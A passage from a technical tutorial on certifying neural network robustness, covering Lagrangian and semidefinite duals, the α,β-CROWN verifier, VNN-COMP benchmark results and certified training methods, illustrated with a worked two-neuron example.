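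For a ReLU, p·z − q·σ(z) consists of two straight pieces that meet at 0, so its maximum over an interval is at 0 or at an endpoint. For a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), there are at most four points to check, the two endpoints and up to two points where the expression has zero slope. Take p = 3/16, q = 1 and the interval [−2, 2]. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is its value, so the expression has zero slope only where s(1 − s) = 3/16. The solutions are s = 1/4 and s = 3/4, or z ≈ −1.10 and z ≈ 1.10. The expression is about −0.49 at −2, −0.46 at −1.10, −0.54 at 1.10 and −0.51 at 2, so the maximum is about −0.46.

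Dvijotham and colleagues give similar formulas for tanh and for max pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers. For an increasing activation without such a formula, they cut the interval into pieces. On each piece, they take the larger endpoint value of p·z and the larger endpoint value of −q·σ(z), and add the two. The largest of these sums is a sound bound, and finer pieces make it as tight as desired. Evaluating p·z − q·σ(z) only at a grid of points would not be sound, since the maximum could lie between two of them.

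### Three multipliers for the two-neuron network

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the aim is to bound h1 + h2 over the square where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2, and both z1 and z2 have the interval [−2, 2]. The new objective is

max(0, z1) + max(0, z2) + p1(z1 − x1 − x2) + p2(z2 − x1 + x2).

If both multipliers equal p, then x2 cancels and the input's share is −2p·x1, which is at most 2|p|. Each neuron contributes the largest value of max(0, z) + pz on [−2, 2]. Comparing z = 0, 2 and −2 gives

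U(p) = 2·max(0, 2 + 2p, −2p) + 2|p|.

| Common multiplier p | Line above each ReLU | From the two neurons | From the input | Bound on h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h ≤ 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| −1/2 | h ≤ z/2 + 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | h ≤ z + 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

All three bounds are sound, though the last is worse than interval arithmetic. The second column shows how multipliers relate to the lines in CROWN and DeepPoly. If k is the largest value of max(0, z) + pz on the interval, then max(0, z) ≤ −pz + k there. Choosing p therefore means choosing a line of slope −p and moving it down until it touches the ReLU's graph. The multiplier 0 gives a flat line, which is the interval bound, and −1/2 gives the upper line of the triangle.

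No multipliers give a bound below 3. U(p) equals −6p to the left of −1/2, 4 + 2p between −1/2 and 0, and 4 + 6p to the right of 0, so its minimum is 3, at p = −1/2. Choosing different values for p1 and p2 doesn't lower the bound. Reversing the sign of x2 swaps the two neurons, so the pairs (p1, p2) and (p2, p1) give the same bound. Since U is convex, using the average of p1 and p2 for both neurons gives a bound at least as low. The difference of 1 between the best bound and the true maximum is called the duality gap.

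U is convex for every network because it is a maximum, over z and x, of functions that are linear in the multipliers. Every local minimum of U is therefore a global minimum.

### Stopping the search early

Dvijotham and colleagues lower the bound with a subgradient method. Each step finds the values of z and x that maximize the relaxed objective, measures the mismatch in each equation at those values, and moves that equation's multiplier in the opposite direction. In the example, suppose the method starts at p = 0. The best z values are both 2, and any x1 is equally good, so we choose x1 = 0. The total mismatch z1 + z2 − 2x1 is then 4, and a step of 0.1 times the mismatch leads to p = −0.4, where the bound is 3.2. Now x1 = 1 is best and the mismatch is 2, so the same step size leads to p = −0.6, where the bound rises to 3.6. From there, a smaller step size of 0.02 leads to p = −0.48 and a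 bound of 3.04.

The successive bounds were 4, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.04. Each is at least 2, so a verifier can stop after any step and report the smallest bound so far. Researchers call such a method "anytime".

Stopping a primal solver early is riskier, because it works on the original maximization over network values and approaches the relaxed maximum from below. Suppose the correct logit is 1.5, so the specification is false with V = 0.5, and the solver is maximizing h1 + h2 under the triangle relaxation. If it stops at x1 = −0.6, the upper lines give h1 + h2 = x1 + 2 = 1.4. Subtracting 1.5 gives −0.1, which could be mistaken for a proof but is only the value at one candidate point. The solver has to reach the relaxed maximum of 3 before its answer gives a valid upper bound.

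The formula for U gives a sound certificate for any multipliers, so a neural network can supply them, and its errors can only loosen the bound. In *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) trained one network to classify images and a second to output multipliers for the first, which avoided a separate search for every training image. Compared with training on interval bounds, which correspond to setting all multipliers to zero, this reduced the verified error rate from 5 to 4.44 percent on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and from 45.92 to 41.52 percent on a dataset of photographed house numbers at ε = 0.01. They found the difference between the two methods surprisingly small.

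### Bounds on the neurons in between

The proof of weak duality used only the equations and the fact that the network's true values lie in the intervals. If an interval is too narrow, the relaxed problem may leave out the worst input, and the result need not be a bound. For example, if a bug produced [−0.5, 0.5] for z1 and z2 instead of [−2, 2], the multiplier 0 would still be valid, but it would give h1 + h2 ≤ 1 and appear to prove the false specification with correct logit 1.5.

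A full certificate therefore has to justify the intervals as well. Dvijotham and colleagues first compute them with interval arithmetic, working forward from the input ball. They can then tighten any neuron's interval by treating the neuron's value as the objective and bounding it with separate multipliers. This search can also stop at any time, and the interval will still contain every value the neuron can take. Tightening an interval shrinks those in later layers, and a final run with all the tightened intervals gives a better bound on V.

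Such tightening does not help in the two-neuron network, because z1 and z2 actually reach −2 and 2. It can help a great deal in deeper networks, because the bounds from interval arithmetic get looser with each layer.

### The same optimum as the triangle relaxation

The best multiplier bound in the example equals the triangle bound because, for ReLU networks, minimizing U(p, q) is equivalent to solving the dual of Ehlers's linear program (Theorem 2 of Dvijotham and colleagues). This dual is a minimization over multipliers that has the same optimal value as the original maximization. With the same intervals, the best multipliers therefore give exactly the bound that a linear programming solver would find from the triangles.

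This follows from the three-value rule for ReLUs. When z can have either sign on its interval [l, u], the relaxed problem maximizes p·z − q·h over the graph of the ReLU. The three points to check are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which are the corners of Ehlers's triangle. A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so maximizing over the graph gives the same value as maximizing over the triangle. Using multipliers therefore gives the same result as replacing the ReLU by the triangle.

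For ReLU networks, the Lagrangian method's advantages over Ehlers's linear program are speed and the freedom to stop early. The linear program does not apply to sigmoid or tanh networks, which is why Dvijotham and colleagues concentrated on smooth activations in their experiments.

### Wong and Kolter's dual

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, start from the same linear program and derive a different form of its dual. Each layer's multipliers follow from those of the next layer, so a single pass from the output to the input computes nearly all of them. The pass resembles backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network. For an upper bound on h1 + h2, the pass works as follows.

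1. Start with the coefficient 1 at the output and multiply by the last layer's weights. Each of the two neurons gets the coefficient 1.
2. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, multiply a positive coefficient by u/(u − l) and a negative one by a number α between 0 and 1. Here both coefficients become 1/2. A ReLU that is always active would leave its coefficient unchanged, and one that is always inactive would set it to 0.
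3. Multiply by the first layer's weights, which gives the coefficients (1, 0) for x1 and x2.
4. Add up the bound. The input ball contributes ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 1. Each ReLU with a positive coefficient contributes −l times that coefficient, which is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The total is 3.

The biases and the nominal input would also contribute, but here they are zero.

The only free parameters are the slopes α of the lower lines h ≥ αz, one for each ReLU whose input can have either sign. For h1 − h2, the coefficients after step 2 are 1/2 and −α, and the bound is |1/2 − α| + 1/2 + α + 1. This is 2 for any α up to 1/2 and rises to 3 at α = 1, matching the results for DeepPoly's and CROWN's lower lines in the previous section.

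Wong and Kolter usually set α = u/(u − l), the slope that Fast-Lin uses, instead of searching for the best α. The whole pass is then linear, and the bound takes about as much computation as a gradient, so it is practical to compute at every step of training. They find the intervals for the hidden neurons in the same way, one layer at a time, using the intervals from earlier layers to bound the next.

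The two duals have the same optimum for ReLU networks, but the search for it differs. In Wong and Kolter's form, α must stay between 0 and 1, and Dvijotham and colleagues point out that computing most of the multipliers in a backward pass makes the remaining search non-convex. Their own form has many more multipliers, but these are unconstrained and the search is convex. According to *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, a neural network can supply the multipliers directly because they are unconstrained, whereas a network's approximate output might violate a constraint if there were one.

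Wong and Kolter also apply the bound to new, unlabeled inputs. If it proves that the predicted class is the same throughout the ball around an input, then no attacker can have produced that input by taking an image with a different predicted class and shifting it by at most ε. A system that flags every input without this proof misses no such attack, but it will also flag some harmless inputs.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends the backward pass to networks with skip connections, which feed a layer's output directly into layers beyond the next one. The paper gives a dual rule for each type of layer, and a program combines these rules to match the network, reversing the skip connections. Each rule only needs to be an upper bound on the exact one-layer maximum, so a loose rule weakens the certificate without invalidating it. For tanh, sigmoid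 and max pooling, the paper refers readers to the formulas of Dvijotham and colleagues.

The computation needed to find all the intervals grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of hidden neurons. To make it grow only linearly during training, they estimate the necessary sums of absolute values from random projections. These estimates can fall below the true sums, so a certificate for the finished network needs the exact calculation.

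### Image experiments in 2018

Dvijotham and colleagues tested their method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They estimated the adversarial error rate, the share of test images that have a misclassified image within ℓ∞ distance ε. Computing this rate exactly would require solving an NP-hard problem for every image and rival class, so they computed lower and upper bounds instead. The lower bound came from an attack based on L-BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm, and the upper bound came from the multiplier method.

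Each pair of test image and rival class had a time limit of 300 seconds, so with nine rivals, one image could take up to 45 minutes. When the time ran out, the best bound so far was still used, since a search over multipliers can stop at any point.

They first trained MNIST classifiers of various sizes with sigmoid and tanh activations. For radii up to two steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, the upper and lower bounds on the error rate nearly coincided, so the method nearly determined how robust the networks were. They compared it with an earlier method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which uses semidefinite programming and handles only one hidden layer. That method gave a useful bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons.

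In a second experiment they used adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images modified by an attack. The CIFAR-10 results were, to their knowledge, the first non-trivial verified bounds on that dataset, though they described the model itself as rather poor. Gowal et al. describe it as a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, so by Theorem 2 the multipliers could not give tighter bounds on it than the triangle relaxation.

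These radii were small even by the standards of 2018. Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan and colleagues, had certified networks at ε = 0.1, about 26 brightness steps, but they had trained those networks to make their own bounds tight. Dvijotham and colleagues used networks that had not been trained to suit their method. Their two curves separate at larger radii, and the experiment cannot show whether the certificate was loose or the attack too weak. They also tested the method on other kinds of specification, including one about the sum of two digits.

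### Quadratic constraints

A tighter certificate for ReLU networks needs a different description of the ReLU. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, replace the equation h = max(0, z) with

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h(h − z) ≤ 0.

The first two conditions make h and h − z non-negative. Their product can then be at most zero only if one of them is zero, so h is either 0 or z and the description is exact. Another quadratic inequality, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, restricts an activation x to its interval [l, u].

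Each of these inequalities gets a multiplier, which must be non-negative so that the added term never lowers the objective at values the network can produce. The proof of weak duality then works as before. The relaxed objective is now a quadratic function of all the activations, with products such as h1·x2 that link different neurons.

These products make a difference in the two-neuron network. Put the multiplier 0.7 on both ReLU inequalities, 0.85 on x1² ≤ 1 and 0.35 on x2² ≤ 1. The objective is then

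h1 + h2 − 0.7[h1(h1 − z1) + h2(h2 − z2)] + 0.85(1 − x1²) + 0.35(1 − x2²).

At every input in the square, the first bracket is zero and the last two terms are non-negative, so this is at least h1 + h2. Now write s = h1 + h2, d = h1 − h2 and r = s − x1. Expanding and collecting terms gives

1.2 + (r − 0.35r²) + (x1 − 0.5x1²) − 0.35(d − x2)².

The first parenthesis is at most about 0.714, the second is at most 0.5, and the last term is never positive, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2.415. With a correct logit of 2.5, this bound proves the specification, which no choice of multipliers could do in the earlier relaxation. The best multipliers improve the bound only slightly, to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. The true maximum is 2, so this relaxation also has a duality gap, but it is less than half as large as the earlier one.

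### A bound from the smallest eigenvalue

The multipliers 0.7, 0.85 and 0.35 work because the quadratic terms reduce to negative squares. With other multipliers, the quadratic function could grow without limit if the activations could take any value. But each activation is confined to an interval, so the function's maximum is still finite, and Dathathri and colleagues bound it using an eigenvalue.

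First they shift and rescale the N activations, including the inputs, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Let y be the list of these numbers with a 1 placed in front, so that every entry satisfies y_i² ≤ 1. The relaxed objective has the form k + ½ y·My, where the multipliers determine the number k and the symmetric matrix M. Now choose non-negative numbers κ_i, one for each entry of y, and let D be the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

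y·My = Σ κ_i y_i² − y·(D − M)y.

The sum is at most Σ κ_i. For the other term, let m be the smallest eigenvalue of D − M, which is the smallest value of v·(D − M)v over all vectors v of length 1. If m is zero or positive, the matrix is called positive semidefinite. The subtracted term is then never negative, so leaving it out can only raise the bound. If m is negative, the subtracted term is at least m(N + 1), because the squared length of y is at most N + 1. In both cases

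U = k + ½[Σ κ_i + (N + 1)·max(0, −m)]

is a sound bound. The multipliers and the κ_i only have to be non-negative, which a program can ensure after each step by replacing negative numbers with 0.

At its optimum, this bound equals that of a semidefinite program, an optimization problem whose unknown is a positive semidefinite matrix. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed that program for deeper networks in 2018. They solved it with an interior-point method, a general-purpose algorithm that is accurate but uses memory proportional to N⁴, which would be about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 activations.

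The program of Dathathri and colleagues never stores M. It only multiplies M by vectors, and the software that computes gradients for training can do each multiplication in a few passes through the network. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to N. The program estimates the smallest eigenvalue and its eigenvector with the Lanczos algorithm, which builds an approximation from repeated multiplications, and then uses the eigenvector to adjust the multipliers and the κ_i. It repeats these two steps many thousands of times.

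### What the last step must compute accurately

An approximate eigenvalue is harmless during the search, where it only affects which multipliers the program tries next, but in the final bound it could make the certificate false. The Lanczos estimate comes from a particular vector v, and v·(D − M)v cannot be smaller than the minimum m. Apart from rounding, the estimate can therefore only be too large, which makes the bound too low. The factor N + 1 magnifies this error, so with 10,000 activations, overestimating a negative m by 0.0001 lowers U by about 0.5.

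For this reason, Dathathri and colleagues recompute the eigenvalue at the end with a non-iterative SciPy routine. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the bounds based on Lanczos differed from the recomputed ones by 0.14 on average. This is small but not negligible, since the average distance between the certified bound and the best attack was 0.60. The SciPy routine took about five minutes on the large convolutional network, compared with a fraction of a second for Lanczos, so it was too slow to use at every step. They note that it may be too slow to run even once on still larger networks. In that case, a known bound on the Lanczos error could be used instead, though it holds only with high probability. The SciPy result is also subject to floating-point rounding error.

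### Networks not trained for verification

Dathathri and colleagues focused mainly on networks that had not been trained to be easier to verify. They compared their certificates with those from the triangle relaxation, solved as a linear program, and with the results of a projected gradient descent attack. The results below are percentages of test images, usually the same 500 for every method. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the accuracy under attack.

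| Network and training | ε | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified, linear program | Certified, semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, ordinary | 0.05 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 1.8 | 28.0 |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial | 0.1 | 96.8 | 84.0 | 33.2 | 79.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 0.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional, mixed | 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 5.8 | 39.6 |
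| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial | 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 2.2 | 32.8 |

"Mixed" means that training gave equal weight to ordinary and attacked images. The two methods differ most in the third row, where the linear program certifies almost no images even though at least 87.8 percent are robust. Nearly all of its failures to certify an image therefore come from the relaxation. The methods are much closer on a network from earlier work that was trained for the linear program's bound, where they certify 79.4 and 80.2 percent of images. That network's accuracy on ordinary images was 92.8 percent, the lowest of any MNIST network in the comparison.

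The remaining looseness comes mostly from the relaxation, not from an incomplete search. On ten MNIST examples small enough for an interior-point solver, the average gap between the attack and the best semidefinite bound was 0.80, and the faster search added only 0.10. Better intervals for the hidden neurons helped more. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, replacing interval arithmetic's intervals with CROWN's raised the share of examples certified from 83 to 91 percent. The network classified 93 percent correctly under attack.

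Computing these certificates could take up to 15 minutes per verification problem on one graphics processor for the fully connected networks and up to three hours for the convolutional ones, though most problems finished sooner. The gap between the attack and the certificate rises from 13 percentage points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network to 31 on the larger one, which has about 20,000 activations, twice as many. Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap grew further in preliminary experiments on still larger networks. They concluded that memory was no longer the obstacle and that scaling up would require a tighter relaxation or a better search.

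## Certified accuracy of trained image classifiers

A certificate covers one image at one radius. To measure the robustness of a whole classifier, researchers run a verifier on every image in a test set and report the certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports it alongside the standard accuracy (the share of unmodified images classified correctly) and the accuracy under AutoAttack (a widely used set of attacks). The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

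### Six networks and 60,000 verification problems

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which uses six image classifiers. Three are seven-layer convolutional networks (CNN-7), and three are wider versions. All six went through certified training, which adapts a network to the bounds that a verifier computes. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, tried to prove robustness for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

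| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timed out (%) | Certified plus timed out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
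| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

In the first row, the network misclassifies 1,646 of the 10,000 images. The verifier proved robustness for 6,604 and ran out of time on 658. If it found a counterexample for each of the other 1,092, the robust accuracy on this test set is between 66.04 percent (if none of the 658 undecided images is robust) and 72.62 percent (if all of them are). The same calculation for the wide network gives a range from 60.28 to 74.61 percent.

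The smaller network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. The wide network misclassifies fewer images, and the verifier found slightly fewer counterexamples for it (1,076). Its certified accuracy is lower only because the verifier left 1,433 images undecided. If the same share of undecided images were robust in both networks, the wide network would be more robust whenever that share exceeded about 74 percent.

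The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs. At ε = 8/255 the overlap is narrow, and the wide network could be more robust only if at least 90 of its 132 undecided images were robust.

Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as on the network. A better verifier can raise it without any change to the network. Longer time limits would add a lot of computation, since the 2,994 timeouts across the six networks already used about 830 hours (35 days) without a result.

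Certified accuracy on a test set can also estimate how often the network would classify a new image from the same source correctly and the same verifier would prove that classification robust within the same time limit. With 10,000 randomly chosen test images, a figure of 66.04 percent has a margin of error of about 0.9 points at the 95 percent confidence level. More test images would shrink this margin, but not the 6.58 points of undecided cases. The percentage does not certify any particular new image, which requires running the verifier on that image. If the image's true label is unknown, a proof shows only that the predicted class is the same throughout the ball.

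### How α,β-CROWN reaches a verdict

α,β-CROWN starts from CROWN's backward pass. Ladner and colleagues list the methods that its developers have added to tighten the resulting bound. The two-neuron network from earlier, with z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and both inputs between −1 and 1, is large enough to show what most of them do.

α-CROWN extends CROWN by optimizing the slopes of the lower lines with gradient steps instead of setting them by a rule. The previous section's bound on h1 − h2 is |1/2 − α| + 3/2 + α, where α is the slope of the line below h2. CROWN chooses α = 1, which gives a bound of 3. Gradient steps of size 0.1 move α to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the bound falls to 2.6, 2.2 and 2, the true maximum. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the bound is sound at each step as long as the program keeps α in this range. α-CROWN also optimizes the intervals of the hidden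 neurons, which determine the upper lines.

If U is still positive, the verifier splits the ball into two cases by the sign of a ReLU's input, as in the three-case proof for the two-neuron network. Together the cases contain every input in the ball, so the larger of their bounds is a sound bound on V.

A case is useful only if the bound takes its sign condition into account. Consider h1 − h2 in the case z2 ≥ 0. There h2 equals z2, and the upper line for h1 gives

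h1 − h2 ≤ z1/2 + 1 − z2 = −x1/2 + 3x2/2 + 1,

which is 3 at (−1, 1). But z2 is −2 at that input, so it does not belong to this case. The method called β-CROWN adds β·z2 to the bound, where β is a multiplier that must not be negative. Since z2 ≥ 0 throughout the case, the added term can never lower the bound below the true value. The maximum over the square becomes

|β − 1/2| + |3/2 − β| + 1,

which is 2, the exact value, for any β from 1/2 to 3/2. In the opposite case, z2 ≤ 0, the method subtracts β·z2 instead. The program adjusts the β values by gradient steps together with the slopes, and a graphics processor can do this for many cases at once.

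Cutting planes are additional linear inequalities that exclude part of the relaxation. Two components of α,β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, use them, and BICCOS infers its cuts from cases that branch and bound has already proved. To see how, let s1 be 1 if the first ReLU is active and 0 if it is not, and define s2 in the same way. Since each hidden value is at most 2, and is 0 when its ReLU is inactive, h1 ≤ 2s1 and h2 ≤ 2s2. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which both ReLUs are active. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy s1 + s2 ≤ 1, which gives

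h1 + h2 ≤ 2s1 + 2s2 ≤ 2.

With a correct logit of 2.5, this one inequality proves all the remaining cases together. The cut excludes some real inputs, such as (1, 0.5), where both ReLUs are active, but the specification has already been shown to hold at all of them, so no counterexample is excluded.

The verifier can shrink the input region by the same reasoning. In the two-neuron network, Ehlers's triangles rule out a violation wherever x1 is below 0.5, so the verifier can ignore three quarters of the square. α,β-CROWN added a general version of this step, called Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that Clip-and-Verify cut the total running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

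The order of the cases also matters for a false specification, because a single counterexample ends the search. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which the first split produces two cases with upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.0 on the violation. Taking the cases in the order they were created requires seven bound computations, while starting with the 2.0 case leads to a counterexample after five. On 690 problems with MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, their ordering made verification up to 80 times faster, and it helped most when the specification was false. For a true specification, the verifier has to prove every case in any order.

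For ReLU networks, branch and bound with these bounds is complete in principle. Once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the remaining problem is a linear program, and by duality the best β values give its exact maximum. A gradient search may only approach this maximum, so cases where V is 0 or barely below it may require an exact solver. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles the variables s1 and s2 directly. Splitting a sigmoid's interval makes its two lines fit better, but the function is still curved on each piece, so finitely many splits may not make the relaxation exact.

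Completeness says nothing about what happens within 1,000 seconds. The soundness arguments, for their part, assume exact arithmetic, whereas α,β-CROWN computes in floating point.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Optimizing slopes cannot replace branching, because it is still subject to the convex relaxation barrier that Salman and colleagues measured in 2019. The barrier applies to every method that encloses the graph of each ReLU in a separate convex set. On an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the graph includes the points (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so any convex set that encloses the graph also contains the triangle with those corners. With the same intervals, no such method can therefore give a tighter bound than the triangles do.

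DeepPoly, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's dual and the Lagrangian bounds for ReLU networks all relax each neuron separately, so none can give a tighter bound than the linear program that replaces each ReLU with a triangle and uses the same fixed intervals. α-CROWN can do slightly better than this linear program because it also tightens the intervals, but it still relaxes each neuron separately.

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in one convex set. In the two-neuron network, the possible pairs (z1, z2) form the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The sum h1 + h2 is at most 2 throughout this diamond, and therefore also in the smallest convex set that contains all the resulting values of z1, z2, h1 and h2. The joint relaxation thus gives the exact bound of 2, while the two triangles give 3. But if the verifier uses only the range [−2, 2] for each of z1 and z2, the smallest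 joint set is the two triangles combined, and the bound stays at 3.

Such joint information takes a lot of computation to obtain. A layer with 1,000 ReLUs of undecided sign has 499,500 pairs, and finding the exact range of a large group is as hard as the original problem. Practical methods therefore choose a limited number of groups or cuts and use branching for the rest. MN-BaB, a complete verifier that researchers have used to measure certified accuracy, combines multi-neuron relaxations with branch and bound in this way.

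The 2026 competition shows how much the tools gain by going beyond single-neuron relaxations. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branching or cuts. The table compares how many specifications SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each proved.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
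| Fully connected image classifiers | 180 | 21 | 25 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 0 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 200 | 0 | 139 |

Single-neuron bounds are nearly always good enough for the malware classifiers. They prove nothing on the last three benchmarks, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the two residual network benchmarks exclude the images that plain CROWN could certify. The results also do not separate the effect of cuts from that of branching.

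SuperSimple's attack found 11 counterexamples on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, as many as any other tool found. The more elaborate tools therefore outperformed SuperSimple on this benchmark only in proving specifications that hold.

α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 problems, but 38/60 is not an estimate of how often it succeeds on such networks. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, sorted the earlier results by running time. For each network he drew two problems that had taken under 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Timeouts thus make up 30 percent of the sample, compared with 5 percent of the original 60,000 problems. The competition also allowed only six hours for the whole set, an average of six minutes per problem.

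### Training a network for its own certificate

Certified training includes a bound on the worst case in the quantity that training minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which grows with each rival's lead over the correct class. If U_j is a sound upper bound on the lead of rival j over the input ball, then the verified loss

log(1 + Σ exp(U_j)), summed over all rivals j,

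is at least as large as the loss at any input in the ball. Lowering it makes the network more robust, makes the bound tighter, or does both.

In the two-neuron network with a correct logit of 2.5, the true worst case is V = −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. Interval arithmetic gives U = 1.5 and a verified loss of 1.70. If the weights are changed so that z1 and z2 both equal x1, the largest value of h1 + h2 is still 2, so V is unchanged. But each hidden value now lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic also gives a maximum of 2, and the verified loss falls to 0.47. Training on interval bounds therefore favours the second network, although it is no more robust than the first.

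The second network ignores x2. At the input (0, 1), the first network computes h1 + h2 = 1 and the second computes 0. If the correct label depends on x2, the second network will make more mistakes on unmodified inputs. This example simplifies a real trade-off. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that networks from certified training generally have much lower standard accuracy than conventionally trained ones.

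They compare four methods, all based on interval bound propagation (IBP).

- IBP training minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the verified loss. The weight shifts toward the verified loss during training, while ε grows from zero to its final value.
- CROWN-IBP uses interval arithmetic for the hidden neurons and CROWN's lines for the final bound.
- SABR runs an attack to find a bad point in the ball and applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box around that point.
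- MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted sum of the verified loss and the loss at an input found by an attack.

SABR's small box leaves out part of the ball, so its training loss is not a sound bound. MTL-IBP's loss is not sound either, because its weighted sum can fall below the true worst-case loss. The final certificates are still sound for both methods, because a verifier computes them after training for the whole ball. Both training losses are less reliable than a sound bound, but they put less pressure on the network to suit interval arithmetic.

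Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet the most successful methods train with them. A much stronger verifier then certifies the finished network. The six networks in the first table were trained with MTL-IBP and verified with α,β-CROWN. The CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 has a standard accuracy of 83.54 percent and a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent. Dathathri and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network from 2020, which had only adversarial training, had a standard accuracy of 80.3 percent and a certified accuracy of 32.8 percent at the same radius. The verifiers, architectures and numbers of test images differ, so training accounts for only part of the improvement.

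Standard accuracy falls steeply as the training radius increases. The CNN-7 trained for ε = 8/255 classifies 57.19 percent of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, 26 percentage points fewer than the one trained for ε = 2/255.

### Comparing methods along the whole trade-off

Each training method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of one network per method may reflect the chosen settings more than the methods. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results that none of its other results beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. They used an automated search to find good settings, training 300 networks per method and benchmark, and then ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of the best.

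At the small radii, 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, SABR gave the best results when standard accuracy had priority, and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP improved on earlier published results by about 2 percent in both standard and certified accuracy. Better settings also helped the older methods. For example, they raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 by nearly 6 percent over the best earlier results.

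At ε = 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front and differ only modestly. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark of certified training, had already suggested that the methods converge to the same certified accuracy at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues confirm this and conclude that certified training has made only marginal progress at larger radii since the first IBP training. Newer methods appeared to improve on older ones partly because the older ones had been run with poorly chosen settings.

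They also examined the common practice of choosing settings by test-set results. Choosing them on a separate part of the training data instead gave worse fronts throughout, and they conclude that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance. The certificates remain valid despite this bias, because each proof concerns a fixed network and a fixed image. However, the bias affects inference from the test set to new images, since the margin of error calculated earlier assumes that nobody used the test images to select the network.

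Reducing the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. At ε = 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend training networks that are quick to verify instead of spending more time on the last few images.

Other recent work trains a certified network with the help of a teacher, a second network that is robust against attacks but hard to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) applies this idea to ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, using photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Training took about four days, and verification took about twelve.

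### The largest certified networks

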